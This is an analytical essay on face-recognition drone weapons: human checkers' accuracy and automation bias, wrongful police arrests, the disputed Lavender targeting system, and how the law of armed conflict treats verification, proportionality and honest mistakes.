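The human score comes from a 2009 experiment in which online workers judged whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs from the collection showed the same person. They were right 99.20 percent of the time with the whole photographs, 97.53 percent when the researchers blacked out almost everything except the face, and 94.27 percent when the researchers hid only the face. Some photographs of the same person had the same background, so workers could match them without seeing the face.

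The figure also overstates what one person can do, because ten workers judged each pair and the researchers averaged their answers. Many of the faces belonged to celebrities, whom the workers may have known. The researchers also paired different people at random, so most of those pairs were easy to tell apart. A soldier checking an alert would see a stranger whom the software had picked out for looking like the target.

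*Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) reports a software score of 98.52 percent on this benchmark, above the human score of 97.53 percent. Beating that score is not enough to make a human check unnecessary, even on good pictures. On the benchmark's home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, its makers say they published the collection to help research, not to vet commercial products before deployment. They also say that results from comparing pairs of pictures are a very poor guide to results from searching for one face among many.

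Even a small error rate can produce many false matches in a crowd. If errors were equally likely for matching and non-matching pairs, a human checker with 97.53 percent accuracy would mistake more than 120 people in a crowd of 5,000 for the target, and software with 99.6 percent accuracy would mistake 20.

In *MegaFace*, Miller, Brossard and colleagues (2015) tested people on a real search by having online workers compare photographs of 100 celebrities with 10,000 pictures of strangers, mixed with true matches. A true match ranked above all the strangers only 23.9 percent of the time, but it reached the top ten 91.13 percent of the time. At a threshold that accepted 1 in 500 strangers as a match, the workers recognised 41.6 percent of the genuine pairs. They earned one cent for every ten pairs in the main task, so they may not have looked carefully.

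Software was also less accurate when it had to search many faces. Google's FaceNet scored 99.6 percent on pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, but it put the right person first in only about 75 percent of searches among a million strangers. London's police figures show that today's software is much better.

### Checking faces that a machine has picked

Someone who checks alerts doesn't have to search the crowd, but he has to judge harder cases because the software has already discarded all the easy ones.

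*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) examines this problem at the Australian passport office. For each applicant, commercial software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide they were absent.

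| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff normally checked about 60 lists a day, yet did no better than untrained people. Their individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent and were unrelated to years of service. The examiners missed the right face as often as everyone else, but they chose a wrong face much less often, which is the error that matters most for a weapon. The study had only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and it can't show whether the advantage came from training or talent.

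These scores probably understate how well people would judge a single alert. Choosing among eight faces is harder than judging one, and some of the photographs were taken many years apart. But the researchers' explanation for the errors applies to any large search. The more faces the software searches, the closer the lookalikes it finds, and the harder they are for a person to reject. A drone's alerts would be harder to check for the same reason if the watchlist were long or the crowd included the target's brothers.

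A unit on the ground might see the matched man in person. Passport officers have done a similar task, comparing people in front of them with photographs on identity cards. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that they accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else. According to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people can get up to 20 percent of pairs wrong even with good photographs taken in similar light. They also become worse at noticing that a pair shows two different people during a long session and under time pressure. This supports Rosenzweig and Pacholska's point that tired soldiers make mistakes that software does not.

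Armies could at least choose their checkers carefully, and selection may help more than experience does because scores vary so much between people. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* looks at how to select passport staff for this work. London's police have for about a decade had a unit of "super-recognisers", officers with an exceptional ability to recall faces, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026).

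A checker can be far less accurate than the software and still be useful. Suppose the software wrongly matches 1 stranger in 10,000 and the checker approves 14 percent of those false matches. Only 14 strangers in a million would then be wrongly matched and approved, compared with 100 wrongly matched by the software alone. The checker would also reject some correct matches. Rosenzweig and Pacholska argue for dropping the check once machines surpass people, but their argument leaves out this benefit. The benefit depends on whether the checker catches the mistakes the software makes. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* reports that combining people's decisions with the software's gave better results than the software alone.

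### How the machine's answer sways people

The sevenfold improvement requires a checker who judges independently of the machine. Experiments suggest that people often don't once they have seen its answer.

Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces labeled with a fictitious computer program's verdict. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the label was right in 60 percent of cases, wrong in 20 percent and "unresolved" in the rest. People did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even when told to ignore it.

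A colleague's opinion has the same effect. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw earlier decisions supposedly made by a computer, some saw decisions supposedly made by a person, and others saw none. The decisions influenced the ratings, and their supposed source made no difference. So a second officer who hears that the first has confirmed the match is a weaker safeguard than he seems.

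The software's influence on a human checker grows in conditions a drone would often encounter. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people relied more on the software's decision when the faces were masked (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*). Time pressure also makes people rely on it more. A checker will therefore probably defer to the software most when the target's face is half hidden and there are only seconds to decide, which is also when the software is least reliable.

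Human checks are less reliable when errors are rare. White and Dunn's team cite laboratory work in which people became worse at spotting mismatches when only a tenth of the cases were mismatches. In London, only about 1 alert in 200 was wrong in 2024–25, so an officer who approved every alert without looking would have been right 99.5 percent of the time, and his record would not have revealed that he wasn't checking. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that software can help people notice rare mismatches but also biases them, and describes the results of people and software working together so far as "far from ideal".

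The effect on a weapon can be large. In the earlier example, a drone looked for one man among 5,000 strangers, with a false match rate of one in 10,000. Suppose a checker approves 90 percent of correct matches. The table shows what happens if he also approves 14 percent of false matches, as the passport officers did, or 50 percent, an invented figure for a checker swayed by the software.

| Check | Expected false matches approved | Right, if the target is probably absent (10% chance he is there) | Right, if he is probably there (90%) |
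|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 15% | 62% |
| Checker approves 14% of false matches | 0.07 | 54% | 91% |
| Checker approves 50% of false matches | 0.25 | 24% | 74% |

An operator can't tell which of these forecasts to use without knowing how easily the human checker is swayed. Adding a checker makes wrong attacks rarer in both cases, but it also adds an error rate that varies with the person, the time of day and the quality of the image.

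The check can even lead to more wrong attacks if the operator lowers the threshold because he expects a human to catch the extra mistakes. If the lower threshold makes false matches ten times as common and the checker approves 14 percent of them, 1.4 times as many will get through as under the old threshold with no check. If the checker approves half, five times as many will get through.

### Police checks under ordinary pressure

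British police have a rule that should prevent a false match from leading straight to an arrest. When they search custody photographs for a suspect, they must treat any match as intelligence, not evidence, and corroborate it before acting. In November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to make further enquiries.

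Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took what the inspectors' report calls "inappropriate investigative action", quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. A match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national police database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

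How often the human check fails is unknown. Police make more than 300,000 of these searches a year, so a small number of bad cases could mean a very low failure rate, but only if the inspectors saw most of them. That seems unlikely, since the forces keep poor records. LBC reports that only two forces had audited the required number of searches, while 22 had sent in incomplete figures or none. The inspectors could not establish whether the software's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. An army with records this poor could not forecast how well its checkers would perform.

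The arrest of Alvi Choudhury shows how a check can fail even when officers carry it out. In January 2026, police arrested Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had never been to Milton Keynes and was working at the time of the crime. Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* says that he spent ten hours in a cell before officers showed him a picture of the suspect. When he asked whether it looked anything like him, they laughed at the lack of resemblance.

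Thames Valley Police later acknowledged that bias in the software might have led to Choudhury's arrest, but denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest. If so, officers checked a false match and confirmed it. They had compared the same two faces as the software, and probably knew that it had selected Choudhury. The officers who came to his door were from another force, Hampshire Constabulary, and apparently acted on Thames Valley's conclusion. A pilot who receives a confirmed match from an analyst would be in much the same position as the Hampshire officers.

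There are other cases like Choudhury's. Big Brother Watch mentions a roofer from Harlesden, in London, whom police took to court. Police in the American city of Jacksonville made wrongful arrests after treating candidates from a face search as probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, presents the arrests as a failure to investigate independently.

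London's live cameras have a better record. They wrongly flagged ten people in 2024–25, and none was arrested, although officers stopped six of them. Officers therefore dismissed at most four of the ten by eye and needed a short conversation to clear the rest. Ten cases are very few, and an officer may stop someone just to settle a doubt, because a mistaken stop takes only a few minutes. An officer would presumably want to be surer before approving an attack. Even so, the London checks seem to have worked more by asking people who they were than by comparing faces.

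Officers can also learn things by talking to someone that a picture would not show. Biometric Update reports that police cameras at Manchester's Caribbean Carnival in August 2026 produced 34 alerts and 11 arrests. Many of the other alerts were for registered sex offenders, and officers checked whether they were keeping to their legal conditions.

### Which checks add evidence

A drone can't stop a man and ask his name. A unit on the ground sometimes can, at considerable risk to itself, and otherwise the checker needs another source of information. Its value depends on how much more often it confirms the right person than the wrong one:

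odds after the check = odds before × (chance of confirming the right person) / (chance of confirming the wrong one)

The alert that had a 15 percent chance of being right had odds of 0.18 to 1. Suppose the army can locate the target's phone to within a few metres, and finds it beside the matched man 80 percent of the time if he is the target and 2 percent of the time if he is not. Finding the phone there multiplies the odds by 80/2, or 40, which raises them to 7.2 to 1, a chance of 88 percent. But if the matched man is either the target or a brother who lives in the same house and is near the phone 40 percent of the time, finding the phone only doubles the odds, and the chance rises to 26 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a check can be much better at distinguishing the target from strangers than from relatives.

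Having a person look at the same image again is the weakest check, especially when the software's result is on the screen. If the image is blurred, neither the person nor the software can recover the missing detail. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, notes that some British police users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. A second face-recognition program would have to use the same image, and would be just as likely to mistake the target's identical twin for the target.

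The check improves if the person making it has to record a judgement before seeing the software's answer, and if the images include some of other people who look like the target. The checker then can't simply agree with the software. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* describes an experiment in which people matched unfamiliar faces more accurately when they could see several images of the same person at once. To get several images, a drone would have to wait for the person in view to turn his head or step into the light, and abstain if he didn't.

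Evidence that doesn't depend on the face is better still, and only such evidence is likely to protect an identical twin. Someone who has met the target may recognise his voice or his limp, and a source inside the building may know which brother went out. An observer might also show that the target is in another town, as Choudhury's employer could perhaps have done for him.

Evidence used to confirm a match has to be new. If an informant's tip was the reason for sending the drone to a market, the operator has already counted it in estimating how likely the target was to be there. Citing the tip again to confirm the match would make him more confident without making him any more likely to be right. Two intelligence reports from the same informant can cause the same error, because a checker who doesn't know their origin may mistake them for separate confirmations.

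All this takes time, as Rosenzweig and Pacholska acknowledge. They suggest that a commander who doubts the target's identity may have to cancel the attack if the threat is not immediate and another chance is likely. In an urgent case, he may have only a few seconds and the drone's own picture to check the target. Experiments have found that the software's output influences this kind of check most easily, so he should forecast the outcome almost as if nobody were checking.

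## Why the right face may not be a lawful target

Even if every check shows that the man below the drone is the man on the watchlist, attacking him may be unlawful. A face match is evidence only of who he is, and the operator also has to know whether the law allows an attack on him at that moment and who else the attack would hurt.

In a war between uniformed armies, a person's identity hardly matters, because soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers without knowing who they are. Face recognition is most useful in wars against fighters who dress like civilians, where it is also hardest to determine who is a lawful target.

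### Who loses protection, and for how long

The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance* (2009), which is influential but not binding, describes two ways in which someone outside a state's armed forces can become a lawful target. He may have a continuous combat function, meaning that he belongs to an organised armed group and his lasting role in it is to fight. The enemy may then attack him for as long as he keeps that role, even while he is eating dinner. Or he may be a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities, and who loses protection only during each hostile act. The act must meet three conditions:

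- It is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects.
- It causes that harm directly, either alone or as an integral part of a coordinated operation.
- Its specific purpose is to support one side by harming another.

A farmer who buries a bomb under a road where army patrols drive meets all three conditions. A baker who sells bread to fighters does not, because the bread harms nobody directly. A thief who shoots a soldier to steal his wallet doesn't either, because the thief isn't supporting a side.

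The farmer is a lawful target while he prepares to plant the bomb, travels to the road, buries it and goes home. Soldiers who see him digging may attack him without knowing who he is. By the next morning he is protected, so they may arrest him but not attack him, even if they recognize him. A face-recognition weapon would attack him at the wrong time, because somebody would add his picture to the watchlist after the bombing and the drone would then find him at the market. If it happened to find him burying another bomb, the digging would justify the attack whether or not the drone recognized his face.

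A face match can therefore support an attack only on someone whose status as a lawful target lasts, and governments disagree about who that is. The ICRC considers a cook who works for an armed group but never fights to be a civilian. Israel's military told the Guardian in 2024 that any person it identifies as a member of such a group is a lawful target. The US military puts more weight on the circumstances as a whole, an approach that *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts with the ICRC's. Israel's High Court ruled in 2006 that a civilian who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of attacks does not regain protection during short rests between them. An attack on the same correctly matched man could thus be lawful under one army's rules and unlawful under another's.

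### A fighter who surrenders or is wounded

A fighter gains protection when he clearly surrenders, or when wounds leave him unable to defend himself. He loses it if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

His similarity score is the same whether his hands are up or down, so software that only compares faces would attack him either way. Surrendering could even make an attack more likely. In the earlier example, where a quality check passed 30 percent of sightings, the drone recognised its target in 27 percent. If he stops, drops his rifle and looks up at the drone, perhaps 90 percent of its pictures will be clear enough to pass. His chance of being recognised would then triple to 81 percent.

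Engineers could add software that detects raised hands or a white flag, but a man with a broken arm may be unable to signal, and others may not know which signal the drone recognizes. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) raises a similar problem in policing, where people may not know how to behave in front of a machine, and the machine may misread their fear as a threat.

Wounds are even harder to judge from the air. A man lying motionless may be asleep, hiding or unconscious. A sleeping fighter is generally a lawful target, but one who is unconscious from his wounds is not.

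Intelligence gathered before launch is little help in telling whether a man has surrendered or collapsed, because he can do either seconds before the drone arrives. If an army sends two drones after him, the first may wound him badly enough to make the second attack unlawful. Someone would have to be watching, with a working radio link, to call off the second drone.

### A fighter who has left

According to the ICRC, a man who gives up his combat function regains full civilian protection, although a court can still try him for earlier crimes. He looks the same as before, and the camera may show him mending a fence, which an active fighter might also do.

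The operator has to know how recent the evidence of a target's role is. Membership of an armed group is often informal and secret, so a man can leave without outsiders noticing. If 2 percent of listed fighters quit each month and nobody updates the list, 78 percent of them will still be fighters after a year, and 48 percent after three years. The software could still recognise most of those who had quit, because a good portrait remains usable for many years.

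His status is unlikely to change during a twenty-minute flight. But if the weapon waits near his house for weeks, he could leave the group in that time.

### A civilian on the list

A civilian whom an analyst has listed by mistake is in danger even if the weapon works perfectly, because nothing in the picture would show that he shouldn't be on the list. A test of the recogniser would count the match as correct. Independent checks of his voice, limp and phone would make the attack more likely, because they would all confirm that he is the man on the list.

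Israel's Lavender system is the best-known public example of this risk, but the evidence about it is disputed. Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an article in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The military's fullest public answer is an IDF (2024) statement, updated in October 2026. Human Rights Watch (2024) also examined the system, using public statements, interviews and material the military had published.

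| Question | The officers' allegation | The military's reply | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | It marks suspected militants as potential targets. | It is a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. | In 2023 a senior officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes it is Lavender or shares its technology. |
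| Could a listing alone lead to a strike? | In practice, often yes. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that he was male. | No. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike. | There is no public record that settles it. |
| How often was it wrong? | In about 10 percent of cases. | It gives no figure, but says its tools reduce errors. | There is no independent measurement. |
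| Did the army prefer to strike men at home? | Yes, usually at night with their families present. | It rejects the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. | Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a given place. |

Some of these statements could both be true, because the military mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they say people did. The accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. The military told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, yet one of its own officers had publicly described a system that appears to do so. His presentation makes the denial difficult to accept, but it does not show how the army approved strikes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes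 that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

Critics have since made broader accusations. In Kurz's (2026) interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender violates the law of war. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) alleges that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A target list could have that effect even if many of its entries were wrong, because each strike would be linked to a named suspect.

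It is also unclear what the officers meant by an error. If they counted only people with no link to Hamas as errors, a cook for the group would be a correct entry, although the ICRC would not treat him as a lawful target. The share of unlawful targets could then be higher than 10 percent.

According to Human Rights Watch, the developers of the tool in the 2023 presentation gave it data on people the military already suspected, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. A book by the head of the intelligence unit concerned suggests possible characteristics, such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Many civilians lose their phones and flee their homes in a war, so changes of phone or address probably become less useful signs just when an army starts to act on them.

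Such a search can produce many errors because civilians greatly outnumber fighters. A territory might have 500,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters. A tool that flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians would list 9,000 fighters and 4,900 civilians, so 35 percent of the people on the list would be civilians. If officers lowered the threshold until the tool flagged 95 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of the civilians, more than half the people on the list would be civilians.

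No public evidence shows that face matches triggered strikes on people Lavender had listed. Andersin cites a New York Times report that Israel used face recognition in Gaza at checkpoints and on drone footage. She also cites an Israeli commander's remark about locating "dangerous" people from a list, and plausibly infers that face recognition may have helped identify people for targeting.

### A stranger who happens to be a fighter

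A drone may also match the wrong man and still hit a lawful target. Let r be the share of alerts that are right, L the share of listed people who are lawful targets, and F the share of wrongly matched strangers who are. Then

share of alerts that fall on lawful targets = (r × L) + ((1 − r) × F)

We assume L is 90 percent, consistent with Lavender's alleged error rate. The two values of r, 62 and 99 percent, come from the earlier crowd example in which the target was probably present. The values of F are invented.

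| Place | Strangers who are lawful targets | Alerts on lawful targets, if 62% of matches are right | If 99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1% | 56% | 89% |
| Fighters' camp | 95% | 92% | 90% |

In the market, better recognition protects many civilians, but the share cannot rise above 90 percent until someone corrects the list. In the camp, better recognition slightly lowers the share, because a random man there is more likely to be a fighter than a man on the list is. The weapon's mistakes are least likely to harm civilians where an army has little need for face recognition.

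If the stranger is a fighter, the attack has not hit a civilian, but this may only be luck. The operator could still have broken the rule of precautions if he did too little to verify the target. The camera might show the stranger firing a rifle, which could justify an attack whoever he was, but a drone programmed only to match faces would not detect this.

The mistake also undermines the operator's judgement of proportionality. He may have accepted a risk to two neighbours because he expected to kill a senior commander. Killing a private brings a much smaller military advantage, and he might not have accepted the same risk for it.

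### A commander with his children beside him

Suppose the drone finds the right man, an active commander, with his two children next to him. He is a lawful target, but the expected harm to the children could still make the attack disproportionate.

The camera may show the two children in the yard, but not a third behind a wall or a grandmother asleep upstairs. Before launch, the operator would need to know who lives in the house, when they are usually home, how far the charge throws fragments, and how much the commander's death would matter to the fighting. After launch, a child can run through the door when the drone is too close to turn away.

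Designers could make the drone hold fire whenever it detects anyone else near the target. Its behaviour would then be fairly easy to predict, and many people in the open would be protected. The drone should detect whole bodies, not just faces, since a child may be facing away. An operator who accepts some civilian harm has to set a limit before seeing the scene. He also has to know whether the people near the target are civilians, because only expected harm to civilians counts in the legal assessment. This may be hard to tell, since the men around a commander could be bodyguards or civilian relatives.

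The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports allegations that the Israeli army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative and far more for leaders. The military says it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually and does not approve strikes by category. Even if such a limit existed, an officer would still need to estimate how many people were in the targeted house.

Tracking a phone also would not reliably show whether the target was there. Human Rights Watch warns that phone location data is too imprecise to place a particular person in a building, and that people in war often change phones. A bomb dropped based on a phone signal could kill the target's family while he was somewhere else.

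### Could face recognition protect civilians?

A face match at the front door could prevent that mistake. A small drone could also wait for the father to walk away from the house, then attack him with an explosive charge much smaller than a bomb's. Zwanenburg reports the legal scholar Leah West's argument that the law of war may even require armies to use face recognition where they have it, because it could greatly reduce civilian casualties. Andersin agrees that it can help armies follow the law, but says its effectiveness depends on the surroundings.

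This argument is strong when the alternative is a cruder attack, such as bombing the whole house or sending drones to hit anyone in an area. It is weaker if the army would otherwise not have attacked. Precise weapons can also lead an army to attack more often. For example, 500 attacks by face-guided drones that kill one civilian each would kill 500 civilians, while 100 air strikes that kill four each would kill 400.

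A similar dispute surrounds Israel's targeting tools. The military said in a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage". A critic in the same report argued that faster targeting, combined with a greater tolerance for civilian deaths, had raised the death toll. RUSI's analysis also finds that the tools served speed more than accuracy. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many civilians died per strike and how many strikes the military would have carried out without the tools.

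Armies could also use face recognition to call off their own attacks. A drone could carry pictures of known civilians, such as doctors, journalists and the target's children, and hold fire if it detected one of them near the target. A false match would be less dangerous here than on a list of targets because it would usually just cancel an attack, so designers could set a low threshold for a match.

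The danger is that the operator will conclude that no civilians are there when the drone recognises nobody. Suppose the register covers 60 percent of a district's civilians, and the software recognises half of the registered civilians it sees. It would then flag only 30 percent of the civilians it sees. If five civilians were standing near the target, and each was equally likely to be flagged independently of the others, the chance that it flagged none of them would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The real chance would probably be higher, because whole families may be unregistered and the software would miss all their members.

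An unrecognised face is also very weak evidence that someone is a fighter. If 5 percent of the people in the district are fighters and none of them is on the register, a person the software doesn't recognise has a 93 percent chance of being a civilian. The ICRC's guidance requires an attacker to presume, when in doubt, that a person is protected, so the operator should already be counting unidentified people as civilians.

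For an operator who does so, the register helps little in counting civilians near a target. It would help more when he was about to mistake someone for a fighter, such as a journalist whose camera tripod looked like a rocket launcher.

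## How certain the law requires an attacker to be

An operator who can't tell a tripod from a rocket launcher, or a target from the target's brother, must decide whether to attack without being sure. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to try to find out who or what they are attacking, and in some cases of doubt to hold their fire. It does not require complete certainty, which would rule out most attacks.

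### The duty to verify and the presumption of civilian status

The central text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, sets out its main rules on targets while defending autonomous weapons against their critics. Article 57 obliges attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are not attacking civilians. Under Article 50, they must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about his status. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that

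- have no specific military objective;
- use a weapon or method that nobody can direct at such an objective;
- use a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

The duty to verify is a duty to make an effort, which Rosenzweig and Pacholska call an obligation of means, not of result. An operator who hits a civilian may have complied with it if he checked everything he reasonably could, while skipping an easy check may have broken it even if he hits the right man. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it took "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A commander with a month to plan therefore has to do more than a commander under fire.

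Article 50 does not specify how much doubt is enough. On a strict reading, any doubt would protect a person, and an attacker who relies on a face match always has some. Britain declared that the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information he has. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but since 2023 its military's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual does not specify how strong that information must be.

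The presumption concerns whether a person is a civilian, not who the person is. But when fighters dress like civilians, a face-recognition match may be the attacker's only reason to think that someone is a fighter. If the match is doubtful, the person's status is also doubtful, and the presumption applies.

### Why the law contains no permitted error rate

None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for certainty. Their drafters were writing for riflemen and bomber crews, and what an attacker can feasibly check varies by situation. Face recognition adds a mathematical reason not to set a single threshold, because the same error rate gives very different degrees of certainty in different places.

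Suppose lawyers agreed that an attacker must be at least q certain that a match is right. As before, p is the probability that the target is there, h the chance of spotting him if he is, n the number of strangers and w the number of records on the watchlist. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of alerts that are right gives

highest acceptable false match rate = (p × h × (1 − q)) / (q × n × w)

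With one face on the list, 5,000 passers-by and a 90 percent chance of spotting the target, the limits are as follows.

| Certainty required | Target probably there (90%) | Target probably absent (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 6,200 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 99% | 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 5.5 million |

The operator needs a false match rate nine times lower to reach the same certainty when the target is probably away. If a treaty allowed one false match in 500,000 comparisons, an operator could be 99 percent sure of a match in one street and only 90 percent sure in another. A larger crowd would lower every limit in the table, and if a few of the target's relatives were present, all the limits could be far too high. The limits also assume that everyone on the list is a lawful target.

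### Reasonable certainty

Courts and armies have described the required certainty in words rather than numbers. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a commander in the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that soldiers may not attack a person if it is unreasonable, given the information they have, to believe that the person is a combatant. US ground forces entering Iraq the same year had to make a "positive identification" before firing, which their rules defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target".

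President Obama's 2013 policy for strikes outside active war zones was stricter. It required near certainty both that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. Later presidents could loosen this policy, and it did not define what the law requires everywhere.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska find general agreement that an attacker need not be absolutely certain, but continuing debate about how certain he must be. In the earlier crowd example, a match had a 15 percent chance of being right when the false match rate was one in 10,000 and the target was probably away, which is clearly not reasonable certainty. When the target was probably there, the chance was 62 percent, which still leaves more than one chance in three that the man is someone else. An attacker who takes the presumption of civilian status seriously should hold his fire in that case too, unless he has other evidence.

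### Honest and reasonable mistakes

An attacker can be reasonably certain and still be wrong. The usual rule for judging such an attacker is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. They weren't, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the situation had looked that way to him at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that the Rendulic rule means judging commanders by the information "reasonably available" to them when they decided, not by what came out later.

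Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake must be reasonable or only honest. The answer partly depends on what the attacker is accused of. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant if it meant he lacked the intent the crime requires, so an attacker who was careless but honest may avoid conviction. In the Galić case, the Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The duty to verify is stricter, because an attacker who neglects a feasible check breaches it even if his mistake is honest. His state may be held responsible for the breach even if no court convicts him.

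On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had watched Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for hours and mistaken him for an Islamic State attacker. The US Air Force's inspector general later called the strike an honest mistake and found that confirmation bias had contributed to it, but found no violation of the law of war. A standard of reasonableness leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it, which in war is usually the attacker's own side.

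These rules all assume that someone looked at a person and formed a belief about him. The operator of an autonomous weapon has never seen the person it attacks, so he has no belief about that person. He believes only that whoever the weapon matches will be the target. A court could still ask whether that belief was reasonable at launch, given the expected crowd, the target's family, the likely image quality and the measured error rate.

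A standard of reasonableness covers what an operator should have found out as well as what he knew. If an honest belief were enough, an operator who had never asked for the error rate could sincerely trust the weapon, and so would have an advantage over one who had read the test results and knew he was taking a risk.

The standard also varies with what an attacker can see or hear. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* contrasts infantry clearing a trench, who may hear a wounded man scream, with pilots overhead, who can't hear him and don't have to recognise that he is out of the fight. With drones, this could favour a commander who chose a weapon that gave him less information. But the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, so a commander who could have sent a drone with a working video link would have to explain why he sent one without.

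### The argument that unpredictable weapons are unlawful

Some critics think that no amount of care by the operator would be enough. Applied to face recognition, their argument runs:

1. An attack is lawful only if the attacker can direct it at a lawful target and limit its effects.
2. He can do that only if he can foresee whom his weapon will strike.
3. Nobody can foresee whom a face-recognition weapon will strike, because its software is opaque and nobody knows in advance which people it will meet.
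4. Every attack with such a weapon is therefore unlawful.

Most lawyers would agree that an attacker must be able to direct his attack and limit its effects. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that this rule mainly governs how people use weapons, so a weapon that would be indiscriminate in one place may be lawful in another. Rosenzweig and Pacholska imagine a drone that attacks a woman only when she is alone in a secluded place. It would be hard to call that drone indiscriminate, even if nobody could lawfully release it over a market. The argument is a good answer to the claim that existing law forbids every use of such weapons, but it doesn't show that an operator could lawfully use one in a market.

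The claim that an attacker must foresee whom he will strike is more doubtful. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack can be lawful even if the attacker expects it to kill civilians. The article's test is therefore only whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission", and its example is an attack on a military headquarters in a city.

Five to ten civilians usually work in the headquarters. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and guns would kill the soldiers and, on average, three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The commander knows before launch that it will probably shoot cleaners and secretaries. The article argues that he is still directing his attack at the headquarters, and that the civilian deaths are incidental, as they would be with the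 bomb. Since the drone would kill fewer civilians, he would even have a legal duty to choose it over the bomb.

This is persuasive for a building that the commander could lawfully have bombed. But when a drone searches a street for one man, the street is not a military objective, and the man may be the only lawful target in it. If the drone attacks a stranger, it has hit no lawful target.

Treating the stranger's death as incidental would also make the duty to verify almost meaningless. In the earlier example with a false match rate of one in 10,000, about a quarter of missions ended in an attack on a stranger even when the target was probably there. If those deaths were incidental harm, an operator could weigh an average of a quarter of a death per mission against the value of killing a senior commander and easily conclude that the attack was proportionate, even though only 72 percent of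 the drone's attacks would hit the commander. The operator should have to verify the target as far as feasible and then also weigh the harm to people near the target.

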